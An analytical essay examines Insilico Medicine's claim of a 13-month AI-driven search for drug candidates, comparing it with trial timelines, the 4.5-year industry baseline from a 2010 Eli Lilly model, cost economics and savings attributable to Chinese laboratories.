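Thirteen months is also tight by this calculation. It is about 56 weeks, so seven rounds leave 14 weeks for everything else. A 28-day toxicity study and a four-week experiment in diseased animals take eight of those weeks if one follows the other. The remaining six have to cover making enough of the compound to dose the animals, examining their tissues afterwards and any work on the target. This is possible, especially if some of the studies overlap. In the nine-month record programme, the same 14 weeks would leave time for only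 four rounds.

Rounds may well be longer than six weeks. Variational AI's *100 AI-generated molecules are worth a 1,000,000 molecule high-throughput screen* describes making and testing an AI-designed molecule of a new type as months of work. Variational AI sells software for this kind of design, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard the results are to test. At two months a round, seven rounds would take 14 months, longer than the whole 13 months. Insilico must either work faster than that or make its compounds in fewer, larger batches. Later rounds are usually easier than the first because the chemists already know how to make the core of the molecule and are changing the parts around it.

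Better predictions can shorten the laboratory work indirectly. If software correctly predicts that a compound will be insoluble, the team can skip making it, and a correct prediction of toxicity can save 28 days of testing. But the team still has to carry out every step in full for the compound that becomes the candidate, including making it, dosing animals with it and waiting for the results. With seven rounds and 14 weeks of other work, the search would still take 49 weeks, or over 11 months, if design took no time. Faster computers alone therefore could not reduce the typical figure by much.

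It is harder to establish whether AI reduces the number of rounds. Nobody gave the TNIK problem to a second team of chemists without the software, so there is no way to tell how many compounds they would have needed, working from the same crystal structures and known inhibitors. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Insilico's low counts across many programmes, but skilled chemists, careful choice of targets and good software would all produce the same result. Insilico Medicine notes that reviewers made the team tone down the AI part of the TNIK paper.

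### Language models and robots

Insilico has since rebuilt much of its software around language models. In the second quarter of 2026 it launched Chemistry42+, which turns a typed request into a series of chemistry calculations. The system uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to call other programs. A chemist might ask which small changes to a group of compounds caused large jumps in potency. The language model chooses a specialist tool to do the calculation, runs it on the team's data and explains the result. A similar assistant, PandaClaw, analyzes gene data, which Insilico says biologists previously had to prepare by hand.

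These assistants probably save scientists a good deal of desk work, but desk work takes up one week in six in the calculation above. Chemistry42+ is also too new to have produced a candidate from start to finish. By December 2026 it had been on the market for at most eight months, less time than Insilico's fastest programme took. The company may have used it internally before the launch, but has not credited it with shortening any programme.

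General language models may soon do part of this work without Insilico's software. On the August earnings call, Zhavoronkov told investors that models from the large AI laboratories were likely to be comparable to Insilico's, though not quite at its level, in finding targets and in some other kinds of biology, and that he expected this ability to become widely available. He said those models already did better than Insilico's on some public tests of target-finding, though not on Insilico's own tests, and acknowledged that the company was "a little biased".

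He saw a much wider gap in chemistry, where he counted more than 700 separate prediction tasks and said that many general models "do not come even close". Some of Insilico's best tools for these tasks are simple ones that take only three or four inputs, and the company trusts them because they have been right in many experiments. He thought rivals would need at least a year and a half to catch up. He also said that a person still has to be involved, partly because medicinal chemists refuse to make a molecule that doesn't look like a drug to them.

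This account warrants some caution. Insilico sells chemistry software and charges AI companies to train and test their models, so it gains if customers believe that general models are weak at chemistry and that Insilico can fix them. Zhavoronkov made a weaker claim earlier on the same call, saying that the large laboratories were getting "reasonably good at some chemistry tasks". He also said that with enough effort, and Insilico's help, general models could be trained to beat the company's own.

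Insilico Medicine has some results that support the same conclusion. It trained a language model with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 78 drug-design tasks. The company reports that the model did better than general models and matched or beat several specialist programs. If extra training is enough to close the gap between general models and specialist programs, Insilico's lead depends more on its experimental data and experience than on any special kind of model. That lead could last for some time, because competitors don't have access to the experimental results Insilico has kept private.

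An independent test would help settle how large the gap is, but the most relevant test comes from Insilico itself. In July 2026 the company began selling a set of benchmarks that includes more than 300 evaluations of basic skills and a second part that covers a whole programme, from the first hits to the candidate. Insilico scores answers in the second part against its own past programmes. This makes the test realistic, since those programmes did produce candidates, but a model may lose points for a good decision that Insilico's chemists did not make.

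Robots could in principle save more time than language models, because they would speed up the five weeks of making and testing instead of the one week of design. If automation cut those five weeks to three, seven rounds would finish 14 weeks sooner, compared with seven weeks sooner if design were instant.

There is little sign yet that automated laboratories shorten the search. Insilico's 2026 interim report lists Life Star 2, an "automated lab operating environment", in a chart of its products, but gives no figure for the time it saves. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* describes an automated laboratory in which robots treated ageing cells with rentosertib, photographed them and measured the effect. The drug already existed, so this work could not have shortened the search for it. The robots also did not make new compounds,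 which usually takes chemists the longest in each round.

In the longer term, the company plans to join all the steps together. In an article written with scientists from the drugmaker Eli Lilly, its researchers imagine a scientist typing a request for a lung drug and an AI controller choosing the target, designing the molecules and directing machines to make and test them. Insilico Medicine (2026) acknowledges in its summary of the article that this may seem far beyond what is possible today. Separate steps have worked in small demonstrations. The researchers want people to keep control of high-stakes decisions because an early mistake by the software could carry through every later step.

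So far, the evidence of shorter programmes comes from the older tools, PandaOmics and Chemistry42, used by chemists who choose what to make and send it to a laboratory. Chemists used them to develop rentosertib and the 22 candidates included in the 13-month average. The obesity drug ISM0676, which Insilico named in 2026, took 14 months, so it does not show that the newer software has made the search faster. A convincing test would give two teams the same target, laboratories and definition of a candidate, and let only one use the AI.

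## What happened after the candidates were named

Insilico took 18 months to find rentosertib, which was in human trials about nine months after the company named it. ISM8207, the cancer drug Insilico developed with Fosun Pharma, took nine months to find and another 26 to reach human trials. Garutadustat (ISM5411), the bowel drug, took 12 months to find and another 23 to reach trials. The candidate found fastest therefore took the longest to reach trials once named. Three cases are too few to make a pattern, but they show that finding a candidate quickly doesn't guarantee an early trial.

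The table gives the main dates, mostly from Insilico's filings, for these three drugs and three others. The dates in the second column are estimates, counted back from the day Insilico named each candidate.

| Programme | Search began | Candidate named | First trial clearance | First human trial | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | About August 2019 | February 2021 | Not given | About November 2021 | Phase III, first patient September 2026 |
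| Garutadustat (bowel disease) | About November 2020 | November 2021 | Not given | October 2023 | Phase IIa, first patient December 2025 |
| ISM8207 (cancer) | About May 2021 | February 2022 | July 2023 | April 2024 | Phase I, still raising the dose in May 2025 |
| ISM3412 (cancer) | Not given | Not given | April 2024 | April 2025 | Phase I |
| ISM6331 (cancer) | Not given | Not given | July 2024 | January 2025 | Phase I |
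| ISM8969 (Parkinson's disease) | Not given | Not given | December 2025 | June 2026 | Phase I |

The first patient entered rentosertib's Phase III trial about 85 months after the search began, and the first patient entered garutadustat's Phase IIa trial after about 61 months. The search took roughly a fifth of that time in both cases. That share will keep falling because neither drug is close to approval.

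### Rentosertib and the two versions of "18 months"

Insilico gave two different end points for rentosertib's 18 months in its *Application Proof*, the draft listing document it filed in Hong Kong in May 2025. In the opening summary, the company wrote that it took only 18 months to go from discovering the target to the first human trial. About 200 pages later, it gave less than 18 months for reaching the preclinical candidate and another nine months for reaching Phase I.

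The second version is correct because the 18 months ended in February 2021, when the candidate was named. The time from target to first human trial was therefore about 27 months, 50% longer than the summary suggests.

The draft carried a warning that its contents were incomplete and might change. Insilico Medicine gave only an average time to a candidate in the corresponding passage of its 2025 annual report. Fortune's profile contains the same mistake as the draft, and the magazine may well have taken it from the company's wording.

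The first trial began nine months after the candidate was named, which is quick. Insilico tested the drug in healthy volunteers in New Zealand, then ran a second Phase I trial in China from July 2022 to January 2023. According to Insilico Medicine, the first trial in patients, a Phase IIa trial in China, ran from June 2023 to August 2024, but GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* dates its launch to April 2023. A parallel American trial had clearance in June 2023 but did not treat its first patient until February 2024.

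The first patient entered Phase III 25 months after the Chinese Phase IIa ended, a gap longer than the whole search for the molecule. A missing permit is unlikely to explain the delay, because China's regulator had already given the drug an umbrella approval covering all three phases. The company may still have needed to agree on the details of the larger trial with the regulator, and it had to prepare the hospitals.

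The Phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and its main results are due in 2029. The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals. It lasted 14 months, including three to treat the final patients, so enrolment took about 11 months, or 6.5 patients a month. At that rate, enrolling 320 patients would take about four years, and the results would arrive in late 2031 at the earliest. Insilico has to recruit roughly twice as fast to report by the end of 2029. Adding hospitals could make this possible, but the company's software does not shorten the 52-week treatment.

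If the results come in 2029, about ten years will have passed since the search began. The 18 months of discovery would be about 15% of that time, and the regulator would still have to review the drug.

### Garutadustat's four years

Garutadustat has the clearest record of the three. Insilico Medicine named it as a candidate in November 2021 and started the first Phase I trial in Australia in October 2023, 23 months later. A second Phase I trial followed in China in May 2024. Both had finished by January 2025. The first patient with ulcerative colitis, a form of inflammatory bowel disease, took the drug in December 2025, 49 months after Insilico named it.

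Of the 49 months, 23 came before any trial, 15 were spent on the two Phase I trials, and 11 fell between the end of Phase I and the first patient in Phase IIa. Nobody was taking the drug in a trial for 34 of those months. The Phase I trials were fairly large for that stage, with plans for 76 healthy volunteers in Australia and 48 in China. The Chinese trial added little to the schedule because it finished only about a month after the Australian one.

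Sources give different months for the first Phase IIa dose. Insilico Medicine gave December 2025 in its interim report, but January 2026 in a later announcement about another drug. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in Phase IIa Study of AI‑Designed ISM5411*, from the trade news site Fineline Cube, gives November 2025. The gap is 48 to 50 months, depending on the date used. Fineline Cube reported that the first results were expected in the last quarter of 2026.

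### The nine-month record holder

ISM8207 blocks QPCTL, an enzyme that helps cancer cells display a "don't eat me" signal to the immune system. Insilico announced the candidate in February 2022, as EqualOcean reported in *Fosun-backed Drugmaker Insilico Names Anti-Cancer Drug Candidate*. The company had made and tested 71 compounds and named the candidate within nine months of "project initiation".

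If ISM8207 took nine months, work on it began around May 2021. Insilico Medicine signed its agreement with Fosun only in November 2021, so it must have worked on the drug for about six months without a contract. This makes it more plausible that Insilico had also started work on its candidate for Hisun, named eight months after that agreement, before signing. To its credit, Insilico counted from the start of the work on ISM8207, when counting from the contract would have given about three months.

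The next steps were much slower. The IND-enabling studies were already under way when Insilico announced the candidate, but the company did not apply to begin trials until 14 months later, in April 2023. China's regulator took three months to clear the application, and the trial started nine months after that, in April 2024. The whole search had also taken nine months. *Insilico Medicine completes first-in-patient dose for its novel QPCTL inhibitor* (Clinical Trials Week, 27 May 2024) reported the first dose.

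In May 2025 the trial was still in its first part, in which doctors raise the dose in steps to find a safe level. Insilico Medicine planned ten steps, from 5 mg to 525 mg, before a second part that would treat more patients at the chosen dose. The company's August 2026 interim report still lists the drug in its pipeline chart but doesn't describe the trial's progress. Insilico and Fosun also still have to negotiate who does what after Phase I, so the next trial may not start as soon as this one ends.

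### What "initiated" means

ISM3412 is a drug for cancers that have lost a gene called MTAP. Insilico's dated history of the drug begins with its applications for human trials, so the time between nomination and those applications is unknown. US and Chinese regulators both cleared it for human trials in April 2024, and Insilico dates the start of the Phase I trial to July. No hospital was ready to enrol patients until December, and the first patient joined in April 2025, a year after clearance and nine months after Insilico's stated start date.

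The company was working during those nine months, since hospitals need contracts, ethics approvals and trained staff before they can treat anyone. But a reader who took "initiated" to mean that a patient had received the drug would date the first dose nine months too early. Rentosertib's Phase III trial has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the Insilico Medicine release that announced its initiation also called it "upcoming".

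The table's dates for garutadustat and ISM8207 are for the start of the trial, while those for the three drugs below them are for the first patient or volunteer. For ISM8207, the press report of the first dose limits the error to about a month. Garutadustat's first volunteer may have taken the drug somewhat later than October 2023, which would make the 23 months slightly too short.

### Why the drugs waited

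The IND-enabling studies explain part of the delay. Zhavoronkov has said they take nine to 12 months, which would account for most of the 14 months before ISM8207's application but only about half of the 23 months before garutadustat's. Rentosertib completed the same stage and entered a trial in nine months. Garutadustat took more than twice as long, which the studies don't explain unless they ran into a problem that the company has not described.

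Money probably contributed to garutadustat's wait for its first trial. Zhavoronkov said the company had to slow down after 2022, though its accounts are less clear on this. Insilico Medicine's research and development spending rose by about a quarter during the wait, from $78.2 million in 2022 to $97.3 million in 2023. The company evidently still had some funds, but it was paying for rentosertib's trials and a growing list of other projects, and may have given garutadustat lower priority.

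A shortage of money may better explain the pause before rentosertib's Phase III trial. Insilico's total assets had fallen to $144 million by the end of 2024, a few months after Phase IIa ended. They rose to $490 million by the end of 2025, largely because of the Hong Kong listing, and the company announced the Phase III trial a little over six months later. Research spending fell to $81.4 million in 2025, partly because Insilico was no longer paying for the Phase IIa trial. These figures don't prove that Insilico was waiting for the listing before starting Phase III. It also spent part of the time analysing and publishing the Phase IIa results, and it received a breakthrough designation from the Chinese regulator in May 2025.

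Partners can slow or speed up a drug's development. Insilico Medicine notes that a licensed drug's progress depends on the buyer's plans. TaiGen Biotechnology, which licensed the anaemia drug ISM4808 for Greater China in December 2025, treated the first volunteer by March 2026. Fosun's influence on ISM8207 is harder to judge. The two companies split the costs equally, but Insilico leads the work until the end of Phase I, so Fosun alone can't account for the nine months between clearance and the trial.

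Recruitment is the best-documented cause of ISM3412's delay. The first hospital was ready eight months after clearance, and the first patient enrolled four months later. Patients had to have an advanced solid tumour with both copies of the MTAP gene missing. Recruitment can't explain the wait before garutadustat's first trial, which needed only healthy volunteers. ISM6331 and ISM8969 each took about six months from first clearance to first dose, so some delay at this step seems to be normal for Insilico even without ISM3412's difficulties.

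Insilico Medicine's forecasts help to separate planned waits from unexpected ones. In May 2025, the company expected to enrol garutadustat's first Phase IIa patient in the last quarter of that year, and it did. It planned to apply for trials of ISM8969 in the second half of the year and had US clearance by December. Its application for an inhaled form of rentosertib, planned for the last quarter, was only a month late. The 11-month interval between garutadustat's trials was therefore mostly planned by May 2025, though the company did not explain why.

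Insilico Medicine's forecasts for new candidates were less accurate. It expected to name a candidate against the glucocorticoid receptor, for diseases caused by too much of the hormone cortisol, in the second half of 2025, but named that drug, ISM6200, in 2026. It also expected to name a non-opioid pain drug in the last quarter of 2025. That programme very probably produced ISM9528, the drug against Target Z, which Insilico named in July 2026.

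If so, the pain programme can't have taken 13 months from project initiation. It would have had to start in June 2025, but by May that year the team already had compounds that relieved pain in several kinds of animal test, worked better than morphine in one, and were going through safety checks. The search must have begun well before then, and the company's typical figure does not fit this programme from either starting point.

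### The candidates without dates

These six programmes are not a fair sample of Insilico's candidates, because the table can only show waiting times for drugs that reached human trials. When Insilico Medicine announced ISM8207's first dose in 2024, it had named 18 candidates since 2021 and had clearance for seven. The total number of clearances later rose to 13. Even if all the later ones went to drugs from that group, at least five of the 18 went more than two years without clearance. An average wait calculated from the table would leave them out, just as Insilico's 13-month average leaves out failed searches.

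The sample may also make the company look slower than it is now. The three drugs with full dates are from 2021 and early 2022, because older candidates have had time to reach trials. Insilico has since gained experience, money and several large partners, so candidates from 2026 may move faster. The sample also has no matching set of drugs from other companies, so it's unclear from these dates whether Insilico's waits are unusual.

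The pain drug will be an early test. Insilico hopes to apply for IND clearance in the second quarter of 2027, nine to 11 months after nomination. The same step took 14 months for ISM8207.

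## Where the 4.5-year baseline comes from and what a shorter search saves

Whether 13 months is fast depends on how long other companies take, which Insilico Medicine usually puts at 4.5 years. In its 2025 draft listing document, the company credits that figure to Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, and calls it the average for traditional methods. Companies that list in Hong Kong commonly pay such a firm to describe their industry, so the credit doesn't make the number independent. Insilico's *Generative AI Leap* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the early phase "can consume 4.5 years". The figure almost certainly comes from a model that scientists at the drugmaker Eli Lilly published in 2010.

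### The 2010 model

Paul, Mytelka, Dunwiddie and their co-authors wanted to explain why the industry was producing so few new drugs for its money. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), they divided drug development into eight stages and gave each one a length, a cost and a probability of success, using data from 13 large companies and Lilly's own records. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) list the lengths and probabilities in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a review of research on drug timelines. The last column of the table follows from the probabilities.

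| Stage | Length in months | Share that pass | Projects needed per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | 80% | 24.3 |
| Hit to lead | 18 | 75% | 19.4 |
| Lead optimisation | 24 | 85% | 14.6 |
| IND-enabling studies | 12 | 69% | 12.4 |
| Phase I | 18 | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase II | 30 | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase III | 30 | 70% | 1.6 |
| Regulator's review and launch | 18 | 91% | 1.1 |

The first three stages add up to 54 months, or 4.5 years, and like Insilico's search, they end with a candidate. All eight add up to 162 months, or 13.5 years. The match is too close to be a coincidence, though Frost & Sullivan may have taken the number from Paul and colleagues indirectly. Other papers also seem to have taken figures from the model. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine*, from 2020, gives five and a half years for preclinical discovery, which is the sum of the model's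 first four stages. Similar figures in several sources may therefore all rest on one set of assumptions.

If this is the source, Insilico describes the baseline slightly wrongly, and to its own disadvantage. The April release counts the 4.5 years from target identification, but the model starts later, when a company already has a target and begins to look for hits. That is close to what Insilico calls project initiation, so the 13-month average, which is counted from project initiation, can then be fairly compared with the 4.5 years. The 20 to 28 months for the pain programme can't be, because they include finding and validating Target Z, and a conventional company would have needed time for that on top of the 4.5 years.

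The model's 54 months is the time taken by a project that passes every stage, which only about half of projects do (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.51). Insilico's average also excludes failed projects, so the two figures are alike in this respect. Whether Insilico abandons more or less than half of its projects is unknown.

### Other baselines and newer data

In other documents, Insilico has variously said that a conventional search takes 2.5 to 4 years, up to 4 years, or 3 to 6 years, rather than 4.5. The speed-up depends heavily on which figure is used. The table compares each figure with the 13-month average and with 18 months, the top of the company's range and the time rentosertib took. The last column adds the model's nine years for everything after the search.

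| Conventional search | Speed-up at 13 months | Speed-up at 18 months | Cut in the whole process at 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 12% |
| 3 years | 2.8 times | 2 times | 16% |
| 4 years | 3.7 times | 2.7 times | 22% |
| 4.5 years | 4.2 times | 3 times | 25% |
| 6 years | 5.5 times | 4 times | 33% |

Insilico is faster in every row, but the claim that it is about four times faster depends on the baseline. The lowest figure, 2.5 years, is also the one Zhavoronkov gives for drugmakers that do their research in China, which Insilico increasingly has to compete with.

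There is very little recent independent data to settle which row is right. Trial and approval dates are public, but companies can keep their laboratory dates private, and Kimmitt and Vieira list the shortage of figures for early discovery among the gaps in the research. The most useful substitute in their review comes from DiMasi and colleagues, who in 2016 reported an average of 31.2 months between making a compound and first testing it in people. An earlier study had found 52 months. This suggests that part of early research had become much quicker well before generative AI, and that 4.5 years may be too long a baseline for a competent company today.

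The 31.2-month average from first synthesis to first human dose is a harder test for Insilico than the 4.5-year baseline, because a company has less freedom in dating those two events than in dating the start of a project. Insilico's chemists had made rentosertib by about August 2020, and volunteers took it about 15 months later, half the average time. The other two drugs with full dates do not stand out. Garutadustat took 23 months from nomination to first trial and ISM8207 took 26, and both must have taken longer from first synthesis, since the chemists made each compound some time before the company nominated it.

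The 2010 model's figures for the later half of development agree better with later estimates. It allows 96 months for trials and regulatory review, and DiMasi and colleagues found 96.8. A 2025 review, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development alone, compared with 6.5 in the model, so the model may now understate how long trials take. Trials show no sign of getting shorter across the industry. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that total development time rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade.

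Analysts still use the method but replace the numbers. IQVIA (2023), which sells data and trial services to drugmakers, broadly follows it for 14 large firms, using each firm's own success rates. Paul updated the model in 2025 with Bonabeau and Schacht. *Pharma R&D Productivity*, the interactive version of their update, has new estimates for 2024 and separate scenarios for near-term AI, a company built around AI, and faster work in China. So Paul no longer treats one set of times as right for everyone, and a company that quotes 4.5 years in 2026 ought to say that the figure is at least 16 years old.

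### What happens to the 13.5 years

If the search takes 13 months and nothing else changes, the whole process becomes

162 − 54 + 13 = 121 months,

or about 10.1 years instead of 13.5. That is a cut of 25%. Three years and five months is a long time for a patient with a fatal lung disease, and few other changes to drug research promise as much.

The sum assumes that the later stages run as they do in the model. The next table compares that assumption with Insilico's own drugs, using the dates from the previous section.

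| Milestone | Months from the start in the 2010 model | Insilico's drugs | Months ahead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial | 66 | Rentosertib 27, garutadustat 35, ISM8207 35 | 39, 31, 31 |
| First patient in Phase II | 84 | Rentosertib 46, garutadustat 61 | 38, 23 |
| First patient in Phase III | 114 | Rentosertib 85 | 29 |

All three drugs entered human trials in roughly half the usual time or less. This is better evidence of speed than the 13 months, because Insilico cannot decide on its own when a trial may start. Their lead then shrank, with garutadustat losing eight months of it between its first trial and Phase II, and rentosertib losing ten months between its first trial and Phase III.

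Rentosertib's main results are due in 2029. If they arrive that year and the remaining steps take the 18 months used in the model, the drug will have taken 10.9 to 11.8 years. That would save 12% to 19% of the 13.5 years, not 25%.

### The case that trials are the bottleneck

Many people who study drug research think the speed of the search is the wrong thing to improve. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), Bender and Cortés-Ciriano examined where faster, cheaper or more successful work would most help bring new drugs to market, and concluded that success in clinical trials matters most. In their view, the important thing is to make a good decision about which compound to take forward. In a lecture in Singapore, Bender (2021) argued more bluntly that a molecule that binds to a target is not yet a drug, and that good decisions about what a compound will do in a living body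 matter "more than early speed".

Scannell (2022) reaches a similar view from the other end of the process, arguing that the main technical bottleneck is the lack of methods that reliably predict, before trials, which targets and compounds will work in people. Trials are slow and expensive, but they are also where the industry finds out that it chose the wrong target or compound. Palmer, who runs Elixa MediScience, wrote in a blog post that AI has delivered "a speed boost nobody needed and a clinical failure rate nobody fixed".

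In the 2010 model, a company that starts 24 projects every year eventually gets about one approved drug a year. Cutting the search to 13 months brings every approval forward, so the first comes after about ten years instead of 13.5, but the company still gets about one a year after that. If the company leaves the search alone and makes better choices that raise the Phase II success rate from 34% to 50%, the first approval comes no sooner, but it gets about three drugs every two years for as long as it keeps choosing that well.

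How much a shorter search saves depends on how it affects spending. Money spent on research earns nothing until launch, so economists add the return investors could have earned elsewhere, which the 2025 update sets at 11% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent halfway through a 4.5-year search counts as $3.24 at launch. A dollar spent halfway through a 13-month search counts as $2.71, or 16% less. If the search made up a third of the total cost counted this way, speed alone would lower the total by only about 5%. The cost of the trials would not change, because the wait between each trial and launch would be the same.

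Raising Phase II success to 50% cuts the number of projects needed at every stage up to and including Phase II by 32%. The company would need 8.4 candidates for each approved drug instead of 12.4, and 3.1 drugs entering Phase II instead of 4.6. According to McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops*, nearly 70% of research spending goes on clinical development. If a quarter to a half of that goes on Phases I and II, the total cost per drug falls by 15% to 21%, three or four times the saving from speed alone.

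Raising the Phase III success rate would also save a good deal of money. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, a scenario analysis, estimates that a new drug costs $2.39 billion when 70% of Phase III drugs succeed and $2.19 billion, or 8% less, when 80% do. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* names Phase III failure as the biggest cause of rising costs at the largest companies, where the average cost of bringing a drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

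Palmer's "nobody needed" goes too far, since patients need drugs that arrive three years sooner. But the main point is right if AI provides only speed. If a company finds molecules in a year and the usual share of them fail, it will launch its drugs earlier but will not launch more drugs per project it starts.

### Cheaper candidates, and more of them

The best reply to the critics is that a shorter search may also cost less, because chemists who finish in 13 months can move on to the next project. If the cost of a search falls in proportion to its length, a search that is 76% shorter is also 76% cheaper, which is worth much more than the 5% from speed alone.

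How much more depends on the share of spending that comes before the trials. McKinsey's figure leaves about 30%. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts it at about a third, and *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* at over 43%, largely because so many early projects fail. Cutting this spending by 76% would lower the total cost per drug by 23% to 33%. That is an upper limit, because pre-trial spending includes the IND-enabling studies, which Insilico's software doesn't shorten. Even so, the saving is at least comparable with the gain from a much better Phase II.

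This result is more favourable to Insilico than the critics' argument suggests, and it has some support. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* points out that lead optimisation, the stage in which Insilico reports making so few compounds, was a significant part of the cost per launch in the 2010 model. Szalay writes in an essay for the OECD that lowering the failure rate is generally the best way to save money, except in the earliest stages, where doing fewer experiments matters more.

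Szalay also estimates that lowering the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. Starting from the 2010 success rates, this would reduce the number of searches needed per approved drug from 24.3 to 10.7, but the number of Phase III trials only from 1.57 to 1.42. Halving the total cost therefore looks optimistic unless most of the money goes to early work.

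A company could instead keep its chemists working and produce four times as many candidates. Under the model, it would then launch about four times as many drugs, but only if someone paid for four times as many trials. If trials take 70% of its spending, its total budget would have to more than triple. Few companies can do that, and the supply of hospitals and eligible patients is also limited. Insilico deals with this by licensing many of its candidates to larger firms, which pay for the trials. This works well for Insilico, but the larger firms face the same limits.

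At the model's rate of one approval for every 12.4 candidates, the 36 that Insilico had named by early December 2026 would yield about three approved drugs. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a lower success rate, with 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I reaching approval, which would reduce the expected number to two.

History gives some reason to doubt that more candidates will mean more drugs. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* discusses "Eroom's law" ("Moore's" law with the name reversed). For decades before AI, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell, even as the industry's tools became far more efficient and compounds became much cheaper to make and test. According to the essay, AI will probably have a modest effect in the near term.

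According to BCG (2026), discovery work in China costs 20% to 30% as much as in the United States. A conventional drugmaker could therefore get most of this saving on drug candidates by moving its laboratory work there, without using AI software.

### Rivals and patents

Speed also matters when several companies are working on the same target, as they are for most of Insilico's candidates. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* found in its modelling that every six-month delay to launch loses money for a medicine that reaches the market. Forty-one months is almost seven such delays. But only about one candidate in 12 reaches the market, so the expected gain per candidate is much smaller than the gain per marketed drug.

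Insilico's lead also depends on the rival. It gains 41 months on a Western company that takes 54, but only 17 on a Chinese company that takes 30, and an ordinary wait for a first trial can use up most of that. ISM8207 waited 26 months for its first trial, 14 months longer than in the model. With that wait, even the fastest search in the company's records would have left Insilico only seven months ahead of a Chinese rival that kept to the model's schedule.

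Insilico's fast search may be more profitable if the company uses it on new targets more often, although drugs for those targets probably fail more often too. Deloitte found that drugs with novel mechanisms made up 28% of large companies' late-stage projects on average but 53% of their forecast revenue, so the average novel drug was forecast to earn nearly three times as much as one with a familiar mechanism. Only six of Insilico's first 33 candidates, or 18%, were first-in-class by the company's own definition.

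Patents give a company only a limited reason to shorten the search. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, so only time saved after filing lets the company sell the drug for longer without competition from cheap copies. If the company files halfway through lead optimisation, it has 12 months of searching left in the conventional schedule and about three in a 13-month one. It therefore gains about nine months of patent-protected sales, although the whole search is 41 months shorter.

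The gain is larger if the company files earlier. Kimmitt and Vieira cite a 2019 study by Beall and colleagues that found a median of about 12 years between first filing and US approval, which leaves about eight years of patent life. In the 2010 model, a filing 12 years before approval would come about three years before the company names its candidate. Shortening the search in proportion would then add 28 months to the protected period.

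US law reduces this gain. It can extend a drug's patent by up to five years to make up for time lost in trials and review, but not beyond 14 years after approval. A conventional drug with eight years left and a full extension would have 13 years. The faster drug would reach the 14-year limit, so it would gain only about a year. A quicker search therefore adds between nine months and a little over two years of protected sales, but only for drugs that are approved and still selling well when that protection ends.

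### AI in the trials themselves

Most of the 13.5 years comes after the search, so AI would have more time to save there. McKinsey reports that AI has already raised the probability of success in trials and reduced the time to approval, though it also advises drugmakers on how to adopt AI. Roland saw an early sign of a benefit for AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's data in the same year that development times across the industry got longer. Deloitte also reports that Phase III took 12% longer in 2024.

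The three trial phases take 78 months in the 2010 model. AI would have to cut that by more than half to save as much time as Insilico saves in the search. Software can help choose hospitals, find patients and write documents, but it doesn't shorten the treatment periods. A more realistic 10% cut would save about eight months.

AI might do more by preventing trials that would fail. Insilico already sells a program, inClinico, that predicts trial outcomes. In the 2010 model, about three of every 4.6 drugs that enter Phase II fail there, after up to two and a half years of testing in patients. A program that could identify one of those three beforehand, without also rejecting drugs that work, would raise the Phase II success rate from 34% to about 43%. McKinsey makes a larger claim for choosing better targets, that genetic evidence improved by AI can double or triple the probability of success.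 If that held across a whole pipeline, a company would need at most half as many candidates per approved drug, which would be worth more than any of the savings from a faster search.

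## How much is due to AI and how much to China

Insilico's 13 months reflect savings from both AI and research in China, which Zhavoronkov's own figures roughly separate. He put the traditional search at 54 months, the search with a Chinese laboratory at 30, and the search with both a Chinese laboratory and AI at 13. Of the 41 months saved, 24 (59%) come from working in China and 17 from AI. AI's proportional reduction is larger, however, at 57% of the 30-month search, compared with China's 44% of the original 54 months.

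The split also depends on which factor is counted first. Zhavoronkov counts China first, when there is more time left to save. If he counted AI first and it removed the same 57%, it would cut the 54 months to about 23, and China could then save only ten more months.

| Order | Saved by China | Saved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| China first, then AI | 24 months (59%) | 17 months (41%) |
| AI first, then China | 10 months (25%) | 31 months (75%) |
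| Average of the two | 17 months (42%) | 24 months (58%) |

The time saving credited to AI depends on whether it is counted before or after the saving from a faster laboratory, because AI mainly reduces the number of design-make-test rounds, while a faster laboratory shortens each one. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of six weeks, or 120 weeks. Using AI to halve the number of rounds saves 60 weeks. If a faster laboratory has already cut each round to four weeks, the project takes 80 weeks, and halving the rounds with the same software saves only 40.

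There is therefore no single correct split. Averaging the results of the two orders is a fair compromise and puts AI slightly ahead, but it relies on a guess about how long an AI company would take without China. Zhavoronkov gave Reuters no figure for that. If AI cuts the time by the same proportion everywhere, the company would take 23 months. If AI always saves 17 months, the company would take 37 months, the order makes no difference, and China still accounts for 59% of the time saved.

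### How good the Chinese figure is

Zhavoronkov estimated 30 months for a search in China, but he cited no dated programme to support the figure, either to Reuters or in the interview that the Hindustan Times republished.

The nearest outside figure is from the consultancy McKinsey, which found that China has sped up the path from early discovery to an IND application by 50 to 70%, according to BioSpace's *Clinical Trials Are Increasingly Going Global*. This path is longer than the search because it also includes the formal safety studies a company must finish before applying. In Eli Lilly's 2010 model, the source of the 54-month figure, the full path takes 66 months, including 12 for IND-enabling studies.

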